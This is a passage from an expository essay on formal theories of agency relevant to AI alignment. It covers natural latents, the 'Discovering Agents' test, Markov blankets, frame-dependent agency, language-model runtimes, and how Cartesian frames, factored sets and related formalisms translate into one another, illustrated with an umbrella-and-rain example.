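Natural latents guarantee translation under certain conditions. Wentworth and Lorell also give reasons to expect that minds tend to use natural latents, but they don't prove it. A natural latent is the smallest mediator, so a system that has to predict some observations from others through a narrow channel will tend to represent it. It is also the largest redundant latent, so a system that can't rely on any single input will tend to track it. As evidence of convergence in practice, Wentworth and Lorell note that neural networks seem to contain many concepts people can recognize, and they cite work by Minyoung Huh and colleagues suggesting that different networks develop similar internal representations.

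This evidence is weaker because the minds in question already have a lot in common. *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically* notes that people share much the same brain structure, surroundings and upbringing, so agreement among people is little evidence that other minds would agree. Its author stresses that latents are always relative to an environment. Aliens who landed tomorrow might not have our concepts, though the author expects them to arrive at some of the same natural latents if they looked around with similar senses. Language models have mostly observed text written by people and very little of the physical world directly, so their sharing our concepts would be weak evidence that the world imposes those concepts.

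If Alice's latent is a function of Bob's, a translation exists, but it may be very hard to find or compute, for example if Bob in effect keeps the forecast in a cipher. Wentworth and Lorell accept that agents who want to talk still have to work out which words refer to which latents. The guarantee also covers only a Bob whose latent fully, or nearly fully, explains how X₁ and X₂ are related, so it doesn't cover a Bob who has noticed that the umbrellas agree but never asked why.

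Eisenstat has a different objection. Demski reports that Eisenstat finds Wentworth's theory too objective because it suggests that there is one correct way to represent the world. Eisenstat wants to allow for things that agents have in common without supposing this. Demski adds that condensation doesn't reflect that preference, since its theorems also give conditions under which one set of latents is correct, up to relabeling. Demski seems right, because any theorem of this form singles out an answer once the variables are given, which leaves room for different perspectives only in the choice of variables.

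A commenter under *Condensation* was more pessimistic, arguing that mathematical frameworks for alignment tend to be too general to prove much without questionable assumptions, which narrow the theorems in ways that are easy to misread. The commenter added that they also tend to leave out something as important as the amount of computation required. In reply to an earlier question, Demski had said that Eisenstat's theory gives some evidence that different minds would organize the same problem similarly, because it proves that they do under some conditions. That answers the charge that the mathematics has produced nothing, but the strength of the evidence depends on how often real minds meet those conditions.

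Kirchner began measuring this. He extracted candidate concepts from the internal activity of small language models, including GPT-2, as they read text. His methods included a sparse autoencoder, which looks for features of which only a few are active at a time, and principal component analysis, which looks for the directions in which the activity varies most. By Eisenstat's score, the autoencoder ranked first on the opening words of children's stories, while principal component analysis ranked first on a task where the shared concept was which of 50 words had come at the start.

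On random stretches of text from the web, neither method did noticeably better than filing each word separately. Kirchner warns that real text may still have shared concepts. He treated each position in the text as a variable, and sentence openings line up by position while random stretches don't. Phrases or clauses might have been a better choice. His result is a practical example of dependence on the split into variables, which here the experimenter chose.

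He says the biggest gap in his work is that he never tested the theorem itself, which predicts that two good condensations will agree. He suggests training two sparse autoencoders from different random starting points and comparing the concepts they find. But both would describe text that the same person had already divided into the same variables, so even a positive result wouldn't show whether minds that divide the world differently end up with the same concepts.

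## Can an agent be found in a description that does not mention one?

To replace an AI system's goals, as the plan built on natural latents proposes, one first has to find the part of the system that has goals. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) offers a test that starts from a list of variables and the results of experiments on them, without marking any variable as somebody's choice. The paper defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world.

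A firm that sets its price to maximize profit meets this definition, because it would charge a different price if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe doesn't, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. Observation alone may not be enough to tell the two apart, since the rock blocks the pipe as well as a purpose-built plug would. Kenton and colleagues raise this problem against a 2018 proposal by Orseau and two co-authors, under which a system is an agent if its behavior can be described briefly in terms of a goal.

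### Changing the rules and watching what responds

In Pearl's causal models, each variable depends on chance and on the variables with arrows into it. Kenton and colleagues pair every variable with a second one, its mechanism, which determines how the variable depends on those inputs. In their main example, a mouse on the middle of three squares chooses left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. The mechanisms are the slipperiness of the ice, the placing of the cheese and the mouse's rule for choosing. Choosing right gets the mouse the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and choosing left gets it with probability 0.3.

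An experimenter who pushes the mouse to one side in a single trial learns nothing about whether it adapts. She has to change a mechanism for many trials, so that the mouse can find out. If she usually puts the cheese on the left, the mouse learns to choose left. It also learns to choose left if she makes the ice so slippery that it usually slides the wrong way. Two further experiments show which variable is the mouse's decision and which is its goal:

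- She cuts a variable off from everything it affects, and checks whether the mouse's rule still responds to changes in that variable's mechanism. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops responding to the ice, so position was only a means. Getting the cheese affects nothing else in the model, and the mouse responds to where the cheese is anyway, so the cheese is a goal.
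- She cuts the mouse's choice off from everything it affects. The mouse then has no reason to respond to where the cheese is, so the earlier response was for the sake of what the choice brought about. This makes the choice a decision.

The umbrella owner passes the same test. Suppose the experimenter tells her about each change before she makes a habit of anything.

| change | rule if she can't see the sky | rule if she sees the sky |
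|---|---|---|
| none | always take it | take it if it rains |
| chance of rain falls from 0.4 to 0.2 | never take it | take it if it rains |
| umbrella leaks, so carrying it in rain is worth −1 | never take it | never take it |

In both versions her rule changes when the umbrella leaks, so whether she takes it is a decision and her comfort is its goal. The chance of rain matters to her only when she can't see the sky, so the experiments also distinguish the two versions. If her aching knee alone determined whether she took the umbrella, she would take it just as often after it began to leak, and the experiments would reveal no decision. In a Cartesian frame, by contrast, the modeler gives her options from the start, as the rows of the frame.

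Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure identifies every decision and goal correctly under five assumptions. The strongest, which few real systems meet, is that every agent makes the best choice in every situation, whatever the experimenter changes. The procedure can still find decisions under weaker conditions, but it may also find some that aren't there. Another assumption rules out agents that share a goal. If a person and a robot are both trying to satisfy the person's preferences, the procedure identifies one agent instead of two.

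The definition also makes precise Garrabrant's idea of agency as time travel, which he struggled to express with factored sets. The mouse chooses before it reaches the cheese, but the arrow between the mechanisms runs from how the cheese is placed to the mouse's rule.

### The thermostat and its designer

Suppose somebody rewires a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold, so by this definition the thermostat isn't an agent. But its designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the heater, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Kenton and colleagues treat most systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, the same way. The training process is an agent because it would produce a different policy in a different environment, but the finished policy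 generally isn't. They consider this an insight, because simple agents get much of their direction toward goals from whatever made them.

The result also depends on which variables the modeler includes. In an example from Kenton and colleagues, a designer draws a blueprint, somebody builds a thermometer from it, and the thermometer's readings are correct or not. With all three variables in the model, the blueprint is the decision and correct readings are the goal. The thermometer becomes the decision if the model leaves out the blueprint, and the goal if it leaves out the readings. Kenton and colleagues find each answer reasonable, and they are right that the answers don't contradict one another, since all three models contain somebody trying to make a good thermometer. The thermostat is a harder case, because it counts as an agent only if the model includes its designers.

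The number of agents can also depend on how detailed the model is. In a common design for learning systems, an "actor" picks actions and a "critic" predicts the reward each would bring. A detailed model of this system contains two agents with different goals, and a coarser model contains one. Kenton and colleagues accept both as accurate. They reject a third model, which treats only the critic as an agent, because it would wrongly imply that the system isn't trying to influence the world.

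Their procedure finds the agents among the variables the modeler supplies. They advise choosing variables that somebody could measure and set, which excludes many, but they leave the level of detail to the modeler.

### Markov blankets

Another line of work looks for an agent's boundary in patterns of statistical independence. A Markov blanket was originally a feature of a network of variables. As *On Markov blankets and hierarchical self-organisation* explains, a variable's blanket consists of the variables that point to it, the variables it points to, and any other variables that point to the ones it points to. Once we know the values in the blanket, the rest of the network gives no further information about the variable.

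Researchers who work on the free energy principle, a theory of how living things keep themselves in existence, use such a blanket as the border of an organism. *Markov blankets, information geometry and stochastic thermodynamics* defines b as a blanket between internal states μ and external states η if

p(η, μ | b) = p(η | b) · p(μ | b)

A bacillus's blanket includes its cell membrane, and a brain's consists of sensory receptors and muscles. *Is the Free-Energy Principle a Formal Theory of Semantics?* divides the blanket into sensory states, which internal states don't cause, and active states, which external states don't cause. If this worked, a modeler could tell which states were actions by checking which influences were missing, instead of having to choose alphabets of actions and percepts as in universal AI.

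The equation is the same condition that makes a latent a mediator, and it holds in many places without an agent. In the story of the bad knee, umbrella and rain are independent given whether the knee aches, so the ache counts as a blanket between the umbrella and the weather. The condition on sensory states doesn't rule out the ache, since taking an umbrella doesn't make a knee ache. The equation is also symmetric, so it doesn't determine which side is the organism. Garrabrant's later definition of a subagent, which also relies on one thing screening off another, had the same problem.

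*The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues, 2022) makes the main objection. In a summary of the paper, its co-author Manuel Baltieri separates "Pearl blankets", which are tools for inference, from the apparently realist use of blankets as the boundary between an agent and its environment. A modeler can use a Pearl blanket to work out which variables to ignore. The blanket is part of the model and can change when the modeler adds a variable. For example, if a model has an umbrella owner see the sky directly, the blanket of her choice consists of the weather and her comfort. Adding a variable for her glance out of the window adds the glance to the blanket. Neither blanket is a plausible boundary for a person, because both include the weather.

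People who work with the free energy principle describe the blanket in both ways. *Multiscale integration* claims that the blanket gives "a principled account of what constitutes a system, and what does not". *Is the Free-Energy Principle a Formal Theory of Semantics?* says we use it to mark off a system "stipulatively", which is closer to the objectors' view.

In reply, Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, grant that it is dangerous to draw conclusions about the world from a tool for inference. But they see a continuum between the two readings and think a sharp distinction hides its value. This may be a fair description of how scientists use models, but anyone who uses a blanket to find an agent still has to show that the blanket is more than a convenience. *Redressing the Emperor in Causal Clothing* (2022)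 is closer to the objectors' position. It argues that a thinking creature has to represent its own boundary to tell what its actions caused, and that this puts the blanket "in the eye of the beholder". Its emphasis on intervention is close to that of Kenton and colleagues, whose experiments can reveal that a rule doesn't adapt, which independence relations can't.

### Agency relative to a reference frame

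Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that any judgment of whether a system has agency depends on the modeler's choices. They define agency as a system's capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal, and adapt four conditions for it from a 2009 paper by Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues: the system has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts what it does in pursuit of that goal. They argue that applying each condition requires a decision that the system itself doesn't settle. They call the four decisions together a reference frame, which is different from a Cartesian frame.

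The example for the boundary comes from the physicist Niels Bohr. A stick that a person is using may count as part of her or as part of her surroundings, depending on what she is doing. A thermostat's boundary could likewise include only the switch, or both the switch and the temperature sensor.

They illustrate the source of action by contrasting a bird flapping its wings with a wall that falls when a wrecking ball hits it. Falling is something the wall does, but the energy came from the ball and its operator. They rely on Kenton and colleagues for the claim that whether a system is the source of its action depends on the choice of causal variables. The thermostat supports this claim better than the thermometer does, for the reason given above.

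Goals are too easy to find. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees behaves exactly as if that were its goal, and one can say that a rock wants to roll downhill. A goal under which every outcome is equally good fits any behavior. To exclude such goals, an observer needs a further principle, such as a preference for simple explanations or Dennett's test of whether describing the system in terms of goals is useful.

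Whether a system adapts depends on which changes count as adaptation. A thermostat responds differently to a cold room and a warm one, so it adapts if any change in output counts. But it always responds to the same temperature in the same way, so it doesn't adapt if its rule must change. Kenton and colleagues use the stricter standard when they say that a thermostat on its own isn't an agent.

Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave a formal definition of reference frames, and a proof, to future work. They also repeatedly call the choice of frame arbitrary, but a choice need not be arbitrary. Some frames predict a system's behavior better than others, and Abel and colleagues suggest this as a possible way to choose among frames.

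### What moves with the boundary

Jiang (2019) studies mathematically how much depends on the boundary between agent and environment in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*. One example is a program that learns to play a video game and shrinks each screen image before its neural network reads it. One can treat the shrinking as part of the environment or as part of the agent. The program does the same thing either way, but the textbook definitions give different values for its actions, because the agent sees the shrunken image in the first case and the full image in the second.

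The best policy can also change with the boundary. Suppose the umbrella owner ignores the window she walks past every morning and always takes her umbrella. If we draw the boundary around her body, the weather is among her percepts, and the best policy is to take the umbrella only if it rains. That policy is worth 8.8, so she is doing badly. If we draw the boundary around the part of her that decides, which receives nothing from the window, the best policy is always to take the umbrella. That policy is worth 7, so she is doing as well as possible. Her own policy is worth 7 under both descriptions. Jiang shows that, in general, the value of a fixed policy does not depend on the boundary, since one can measure it by running the policy many times without specifying a boundary.

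His own example is about learning by imitation. Roughly, a game ends with a random draw that decides which of two buttons wins, and playing well beforehand makes the left button more likely to win. A player who can't see the draw should play well and then press left. A player who can see it can always press the winning button, so she has no reason to play well. Her moves can therefore be optimal within her boundary but useless to a learner who copies them without seeing the draw.

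Abel and colleagues use Jiang's paper to support their claim about boundaries, but they cite the wrong result, a proposition about whether a learner can check a standard assumption from data. His discussion of optimal policies and the imitation example do support the claim. The paper also gives some reason for optimism, which Abel and colleagues don't mention. Its main result is a new guarantee for a well-known learning algorithm. The guarantee's assumptions and conclusions stay the same wherever one draws the boundary. By contrast, in a minimal example with only one possible action, a standard theorem guarantees an average reward of at least 0.5 under one boundary but only −0.5 under another, although the learner earns 0.5 in both cases.

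### Is agency still objective?

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object that on Abel and colleagues' view agency belongs to a perspective and not to the system, so that it can "no longer serve as an objective feature of a system". They look for agency in how a system processes information, and sort systems into three classes:

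- Class I systems respond to their input directly and have no memory, like a simple reflex.
- Class II systems have internal states, so that past inputs matter, but they transform information by a fixed rule.
- Class III systems change the rule itself as a result of their own activity.

They propose membership of Class III as a necessary condition for agency, though not a sufficient one.

Kagan and colleagues' classes have the same problem, because one has to know where a system ends before one can identify its inputs, internal states and outputs. A thermostat on its own is in a low class, but a system made up of the thermostat and the engineers who keep redesigning it changes its own rule. Kagan and colleagues acknowledge that boundaries are fuzzy when one system operates inside another. Their classification also depends on how a device is described. They put classical on/off thermostats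 in Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats in Class II, although engineers often use both names for the same kind of device.

Their objection also assumes that whatever is relative to a frame isn't objective. The speed of a train depends on whether we measure it from the platform or from another train, but two people who agree on the frame can't reasonably disagree about the speed. Agency could be objective in the same way. However, physics has exact rules for converting speeds between frames, while Abel and colleagues' proposal has no such rules for agency, and nobody has yet written them down. Until someone does, Kagan and colleagues have reason to worry that people who disagree about whether something is an agent are only using different frames, with no way to compare them.

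### Language-model agents

A language model predicts text. Developers make one into an agent by connecting it to software that turns some of its text into actions, such as searching the web or running code, and adds the results to the model's next input. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) places the boundary between the model and this software, called the runtime. The runtime controls which tools exist, what the system stores, when it retries a failed step and when it stops. The model receives information about any of this only if the runtime puts it into text. The word "Cartesian" again refers to Descartes's separation of mind and body, but here the separation is a design decision that engineers can change.

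What counts as an action depends on where we draw the boundary between the agent and its environment. If the agent is the model alone, its actions are pieces of text, and the runtime is part of its environment. If the agent is the model and the runtime together, its actions include deleting files and completing searches. The paper reports that small changes to the runtime, such as the format of a prompt or a tool's description, can greatly change behavior even when the task stays the same. A poor runtime can therefore make a model seem less capable than it is, and a minor repair to the runtime can reveal abilities that nobody had measured.

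A finished policy generally fails the test in *Discovering Agents*, because the policy no longer changes after training. But a language model with fixed weights may still plan differently, much as a person would, when it receives a message that a tool now works in another way. The model can therefore pass the test without retraining, though only for changes that the runtime reports to it.

The boundary is also moving as developers increasingly train models on the results of their actions, so that a model learns for itself when to use a tool, what to remember and when to stop. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* predicts that this will make agents less sensitive to the details of the runtime but harder to oversee, because fewer important decisions will pass through software that people can inspect and restrict.

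## Which of these objects can be translated into one another, and what is lost?

Universal AI describes the umbrella problem with an environment, infra-Bayesianism with a set of environments, and natural latents with a joint distribution, while Garrabrant has used both a table and a factored set. Some translations between these change only the notation. Others require the modeler to add a fact that the original left open, or they change the answer to a question such as whether the owner observes rain.

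### Interaction histories and frames

The version where she sees the sky becomes a frame whose rows are the deterministic policies, whose columns are the deterministic environments, and whose worlds are the interaction histories. A row and a column together determine every action and percept, so each pair gives exactly one history. Because her first action is fixed as idle and there are only two possible skies, the result is the familiar four-row table.

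Without those restrictions, she has two actions and six percepts at each of two steps, and the table is much bigger. A policy specifies a first action, plus a second action for each of the 12 combinations of first action and first percept, so there are 2¹³ = 8,192 policies. An environment specifies a first percept for each of the two first actions, plus a second percept for each of the four sequences of two actions, so there are 6⁶ = 46,656 environments. The whole table contains only 144 different interaction histories. Most rows are duplicates, because a policy that starts with "umbrella" also includes instructions she never uses for what to do after starting with "none". Deleting the duplicates leaves 128 rows, and frame theory treats this smaller table as equivalent to the full one.

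In *Agent policies from higher-order causal functions*, Wilson (2026) merges agents in a similar way, treating two as equivalent if they behave identically in every environment. Each agent has a memory, a rule that picks an action based on the memory, and a rule that updates the memory. Wilson proves that the equivalence classes correspond one-to-one with one-input process functions from physics. Such a function takes a complete account of how the environment would respond to each action and returns the resulting change in the agent's memory. It must give exactly one consistent result for every possible account.

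This condition implies that an agent chooses each action before receiving the observation it produces, an order that universal AI assumes. Suppose the umbrella owner could respond to her neighbor's announcement, and he always announces what she will do. If she does the opposite of what he announces, there is no consistent result, and if she copies him, there are two. To get exactly one result with every possible neighbor, she has to choose her action before she hears the announcement that depends on it.

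With several agents, the condition no longer forces them to act in a definite order. Wilson describes a cooperative guessing game, played over many rounds, in which the agents can't store useful information about one another. Strategies with a definite order earn at most three quarters of the available reward, while one without a definite order earns all of it. Ordinary software probably couldn't play the winning strategy, because its steps happen in some order.

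### What randomness requires

An environment in which it rains with probability 0.4 can't be a column, because it doesn't give a single interaction history for each policy. One solution is to put probability distributions in the cells, which makes the environment one column. But an agent whose table has only one column can observe only events that are certain or impossible, so the owner no longer counts as observing rain, even though she still looks at the sky.

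The other solution keeps the deterministic columns and gives each a probability, such as 0.4 for rain and 0.6 for dry weather. But the original environment doesn't always determine these probabilities. In version one, she chooses first and the weather follows, so a deterministic environment may let the weather depend on her choice. Here are two ways to assign the probabilities.

| column | weather if she takes it | weather if she leaves it | first assignment | second assignment |
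|---|---|---|---|---|
| always rain | rain | rain | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| always dry | dry | dry | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| rain only if she takes it | rain | dry | 0 | 0.24 |
| rain only if she leaves it | dry | rain | 0 | 0.24 |

Under both assignments it rains with probability 0.4 whatever she does, so they are the same environment in universal AI. They differ in what would have happened if she had acted differently. Suppose she took the umbrella and it rained. If she had left it at home, it would certainly have rained under the first assignment, but only with probability 0.16/0.4 = 0.4 under the second. Anyone who turns a random environment into a frame has to choose between them.

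Conversely, a modeler can treat any frame as a single step of interaction, in which the agent picks a row and receives the resulting world as a percept. In the four-row table, the best row is still worth 8.8, but the agent no longer sees the sky before choosing. Restoring the order takes extra information. Garrabrant represents each moment as a partition of the worlds, in which two worlds share a part if they match up to that moment. In his example, Yosef picks the first and third digits of a binary number and Zoe picks the second. Yosef starts with eight policies. Once his first digit counts as part of the environment, he has sixteen, because his third digit can now depend on both earlier digits.

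### Frames and infra-Bayesian hypotheses

An infra-Bayesian hypothesis assigns each policy a set of probability distributions over what might happen. A frame can be translated into such a hypothesis by treating each row as a policy and assigning it the set of all distributions over the worlds in that row. Whether an agent can ensure or prevent an event depends only on which worlds each row contains, so the translation preserves everything the agent controls.

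The translation loses what she observes, because observation depends on which worlds share a column. Each row of the four-row table contains two worlds, one wet and one dry. We can build a new table with a column for every way of picking one world from each row, sixteen in all. Its rows contain the same worlds, so the infra-Bayesian hypothesis is the same. But in fourteen of its columns the weather depends on her plan, so she no longer observes rain. An infra-Bayesian modeler who wants to include her look at the sky has to put it in the interaction history.

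### Frames to factored sets

We can turn a frame into a factored set whose elements are all the pairs of an agent option and an environment option. The agent's options form one factor and the environment's form the other, and a partition groups together the pairs that produce the same world. Garrabrant and colleagues allow the agent and the environment to have infinitely many options. Histories of partitions still make sense in that case because there are only two factors, but Garrabrant has only conjectured that the fundamental theorem holds.

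The factored set doesn't record which factor was the agent, so even opposite frames can become the same factored set. The bystander has one option and four columns, while the agent who decides both the weather and the umbrella has four options and one column. A factor must have at least two parts, so neither the bystander's single option nor the other agent's single column can be a factor. Both frames therefore become the factored set whose only factor is "which world".

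Worlds that no pair produces also disappear. Suppose the owner promises never to carry an umbrella, which leaves her one row. The frame's list of worlds still includes the two with an umbrella, but they are no longer in its image, which *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* defines as the set of worlds that appear in the table. Garrabrant proves there that an event an agent can both observe and ensure must contain the whole image, so it happens whatever the agent does. Going without an umbrella is now such an event. In the factored set, this event contains every element, so the factored set can't represent the option she gave up. A modeler can avoid this by keeping the function from pairs to the full list of worlds alongside the factored set.

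Morphisms between frames are harder to translate. A morphism maps the agent's options forward and the environment's options backward, but the definition of a factored set doesn't distinguish between factors in this way. For example, no function between the elements of the factored sets can replace the earlier morphism from the two-row umbrella table to the same table with the dry column deleted, because (umbrella, dry) would have to map to an element that produces a different world. The closest substitute is a third set with a function to each factored set. The third set pairs the first agent's options with the second frame's columns, so here its elements are (umbrella, rain) and (none, rain). The equation that defines a morphism guarantees that the two functions send each of these elements to counterparts that produce the same world.

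Garrabrant told Filan that, for frames, C is a subagent of D if every morphism from C to a certain simple frame passes through D. In the simple frame, the agent picks a world and the environment does nothing. A morphism from C to this frame corresponds to a column of C, because it must send each of C's options to the world that option produces in that column. So if C is a subagent of D, then whatever C's environment does, C's choice affects the world by way of an option for D. When he moved to factored sets, Garrabrant replaced "passes through D" with "D screens off", which made the relation symmetric.

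### Eight agents in three factors

In the opposite direction, a modeler turns a factored set into a frame by giving some factors to the agent and the rest to the environment. Suppose the factors are the weather, what the owner does if it rains and what she does if it is dry. There are eight ways to divide them.

| factors given to the agent | rows × columns, without duplicates | having the umbrella | rain |
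|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 × 4 | doesn't control | observes |
| decision for rain | 2 × 3 | doesn't control | observes |
| decision for dry weather | 2 × 3 | doesn't control | observes |
| both decisions | 4 × 2 | controls | observes |
| weather | 2 × 4 | doesn't control | controls |
| weather and decision for rain | 3 × 2 | controls | controls |
| weather and decision for dry weather | 3 × 2 | controls | controls |
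| all three | 4 × 1 | controls | controls |

The frame with both decisions describes the owner who sees the sky, and the frames with one decision each describe the two partners who share her choice. Garrabrant points out that a model with three factors can represent such a team, with one factor for a member and a pair of factors for the whole team. But the factored set also contains a frame for the weather and a frame for a strange agent that makes it rain and then decides about the umbrella, and nothing in the set distinguishes the owner's frame from the other two as the one to prefer.

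The modeler also had to choose the factors first. A set of eight elements can be factored into three yes-or-no questions in 840 ways, and each factorization gives its own eight frames.

### Objects and states

Garrabrant's *boundaries vs frames* compares dividing a list of physical objects into those inside and outside the agent with factoring the set of complete states into the agent's states and the environment's. Every division of the objects gives a factoring of the states, but some factorings don't come from any division. Suppose the objects are the sky and the umbrella. The agent can contain either, both or neither, but in none of these cases are its options to match the weather and to mismatch it. A table with those two options as rows, and rain and dry as columns, is still a valid frame.

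Garrabrant usually prefers to work with states, because a gene, an idea or an algorithm doesn't come with a ready-made list of parts. He says finite factored sets were largely an attempt to find the one true factorization underneath everything, but he now thinks "things won't be that simple". The four umbrella worlds illustrate the difficulty. One modeler may find it useful to treat rain and umbrella as the factors, and another rain and match, but no factorization of these worlds contains all three.

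Real boundaries are often thick, meaning that the inside and the outside share a border. Suppose the inside consists of the color of the sky as an agent sees it and her decision, and the outside consists of the color of the sky and the strength of the wind. With two colors, two decisions and three wind strengths, the inside has 4 states and the outside has 6. Only 12 of the 24 pairs are possible, because in the others the color of the sky differs between the two sides. A Cartesian frame needs a world for every pair, so the inside and outside don't form one. They form two separate frames instead, one for each color, each with two rows and three columns. Garrabrant describes such cases as conditional orthogonality, in which the state of the border screens off the inside from the outside. This resembles the definition of a Markov blanket, but it concerns which combinations are possible, not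 how probable they are.

### Partitions and random variables

A random variable gives a partition if we group the outcomes where it has the same value. The probabilities and the names of the values are lost. The owner's utility, for instance, becomes a partition with three parts: having the umbrella, being caught in the rain without it, and walking in dry weather without it. The partition shows which differences matter to her, but not that she prefers the third part to the second.

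To go back, the modeler has to add a probability distribution. Garrabrant and colleagues show that converting a causal graph into a factored space loses no numerical information, because each distribution that fits the graph matches exactly one distribution in which the factors are independent. But the conversion adds assumptions that were not in the graph. For example, the owner who obeys the light in her hall has her umbrella on 90% of wet days and 10% of dry ones. If the graph has an arrow from weather to umbrella, her decision for rain and her decision for dry weather become independent factors. The policy "take it only if it rains" then has probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and "take it only if it is dry" has probability 0.01. The data would fit just as well if these probabilities were 0.8 and 0, with 0.1 each for always and never taking it. Nobody can check whether her two decisions are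 independent, since no day is both wet and dry.

The factors that two variables' histories share are sometimes, but not always, their natural latent. When two neighbors hear the same forecast and choose their hats separately, the histories of what they wear overlap only in the forecast, which is the natural latent. The histories of rain and umbrella share only the aching knee, which isn't a natural latent because it isn't redundant: neither rain nor umbrella determines whether the knee aches.

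The two theories can also give different answers about whether two variables have anything in common. In the encryption example, the histories of the message and the encrypted text overlap, but an observer learns nothing about the message from the encrypted text. The two are statistically independent, so their exact natural latent is a constant.

### Choosing is not conditioning

Turning random variables into an environment takes two decisions. Someone has to choose which variables are actions, then replace the probability of rain *given* an umbrella with the probability of rain *if someone takes* an umbrella.

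Suppose a forecast is always right, and for years the owner has taken her umbrella exactly when it predicts rain, which is 40% of the time. Her record contains only wet days with an umbrella and dry days without one. One morning she misses the forecast and consults the record instead. If we write f for the forecast, these are the two probabilities she might use:

P(rain | umbrella) = Σ over f of P(f | umbrella) · P(rain | f) = 1

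P(rain ‖ umbrella) = Σ over f of P(f) · P(rain | f) = 0.4

Under the first formula, the umbrella is evidence about the forecast. The second leaves the forecast at its usual probabilities because she chooses without having heard it.

| | chance of rain if she takes it | chance of rain if she leaves it | value of taking it | value of leaving it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conditioning on the record | 1 | 0 | 7 | 10 |
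| choosing without the forecast | 0.4 | 0.4 | 7 | 6 |
| choosing after hearing "rain" | 1 | 1 | 7 | 0 |
| choosing after hearing "dry" | 0 | 0 | 7 | 10 |

If she conditions on the record, she leaves the umbrella at home because it has never rained on a day when she left it there. She expects 10 but gets 6 on average, because carrying an umbrella was certain evidence of rain but did not cause it. Joint AIXI made the same mistake about the aching knee.

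The record fits all four lines of the table, so the right one can't be identified from the joint distribution of umbrella and rain alone. That also requires knowing that the forecast influenced the umbrella and not the other way around. The record contains no wet day without an umbrella, so any probability conditional on that combination is undefined (zero divided by zero). An environment has to specify what happens on such a day, and she knows that only from the table of utilities.

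In a factored set, "if she had taken the umbrella" is ambiguous when her choice depends on the weather. To say what would follow from it, we have to pick something more specific, and Garrabrant shows that evidential and causal decision theory are two ways to make that choice.

The owner with the hall light illustrates this. The evidential method picks a complete set of facts behind the umbrella at random, weighted by how often those facts accompany an umbrella, so the probability of rain is 0.36/0.42, or about 0.86. The causal method instead supposes that she takes the umbrella whatever the weather, and leaves the probability of rain at 0.4. Taking the umbrella is worth 7 by both methods, but leaving it at home is worth 9.3 by the evidential method and 6 by the causal one, so the evidential method recommends leaving it and the causal method recommends taking it.

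The disagreement disappears if her options are specific enough, as when she chooses among the four policies instead of between "umbrella" and "none". Each policy fixes both decision factors but not the weather, so learning which policy she has gives no evidence about the weather. Both methods then value "take it if it rains" at 8.8 and "never take it" at 6. The rows of a Cartesian frame are already options of this kind. This is partly why frames are convenient, but it is also one of their assumptions. Garrabrant thinks both methods are bad ways to choose, and that choosing well requires looking at how the agent makes its decision. For instance, in a prisoner's dilemma against someone who thinks as you do, you share part of your reasoning with the other player but not all of it.

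### What goes on inside the agent

Interaction histories leave out everything that happens inside the agent. A standard model in reinforcement learning, the partially observable Markov decision process, gives the environment a hidden state that the agent learns about through observations. A Cartesian world model also gives the agent an internal state. Three functions determine what the agent observes, how its internal state changes, and what its actions do to the environment. The agent is a fourth function, which assigns an action to each internal state.

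We can turn any standard problem into a Cartesian world model with the same best behavior by using the discounted reward as the utility at each step. The reverse can fail because the best agent in the standard model remembers the exact probability of each hidden state. The owner from earlier doesn't know whether she lives in the wet place, where it rains on 80% of days, or the dry one, where it rains on 20%. Each rainy day multiplies the odds of the wet place by 4, and each dry day divides them by 4. Her belief therefore depends on the number of rainy days minus the number of dry ones, which can be any whole number. A Cartesian world model may give her only ten internal states, which are too few to record every possible difference. This gap is close to a technicality, since one could try grouping the beliefs into one group for each internal state.

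A more serious loss concerns what the agent wants. The owner might want to be dry (a preference about the environment's state), to feel dry (her internal state), to see a dry coat (her observations), or to carry an umbrella out of habit (her actions). A drug that makes wet people feel dry would satisfy only the second preference. A utility function on interaction histories can express preferences about observations and actions directly, but it can express preferences about the environment's state or her internal state only as far as those states show up in what she observes or does.

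Even with a Cartesian world model, we can't infer an agent's preferences from its behavior. One person might take her umbrella on wet mornings because she compares the results each time, while another does so because she values the rule "take it if it rains" for its own sake. They always do the same thing, so a frame whose worlds record only the weather and the umbrella gives both of them the same row. Anyone who wants to replace an AI system's goals needs to know which kind of agent it is, but translating the system into a policy removes that information.

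### Sorting the losses

| translation | what happens | kind of loss |
|---|---|---|
| deterministic policies and environments to a frame | unused instructions disappear | only notation |
| deterministic agents with memory to process functions | agents that always behave alike merge | only notation, if behavior is all that matters |
| frame to two factors, with the agent's factor marked | a table becomes a set of pairs | only notation, if both sides have at least two options |
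| random environment to a frame with probabilities on its columns | modeler decides what would have happened otherwise | structure must be added |
| frame to interaction histories | modeler decides what comes first | structure must be added |
| factored set to frame | modeler decides which factors are the agent's | structure must be added |
| partition to random variable | modeler adds probabilities and values | structure must be added |
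| causal graph to factored space | decisions for different cases become independent | structure must be added |
| joint distribution to environment, by choosing | modeler says what influences what | structure must be added |
| joint distribution to environment, by conditioning | she leaves the umbrella at home | an answer changes |
| random environment to a single column | she stops observing rain | an answer changes |
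| frame to infra-Bayesian hypothesis | she may stop observing rain | an answer changes |
| frame to factored set, with no factor marked | the bystander and the all-powerful agent become the same | an answer changes |
| factored set to natural latent | an encrypted message shares nothing with the original | an answer changes |

### Where the translations stop

No one appears to have published a translation between infra-Bayesian physicalism and the other objects, but a small case can be written as a table. In the example of the screen that shows a 0, the rows are the possible values of the millionth binary digit of π, and the columns are two accounts of the screen.

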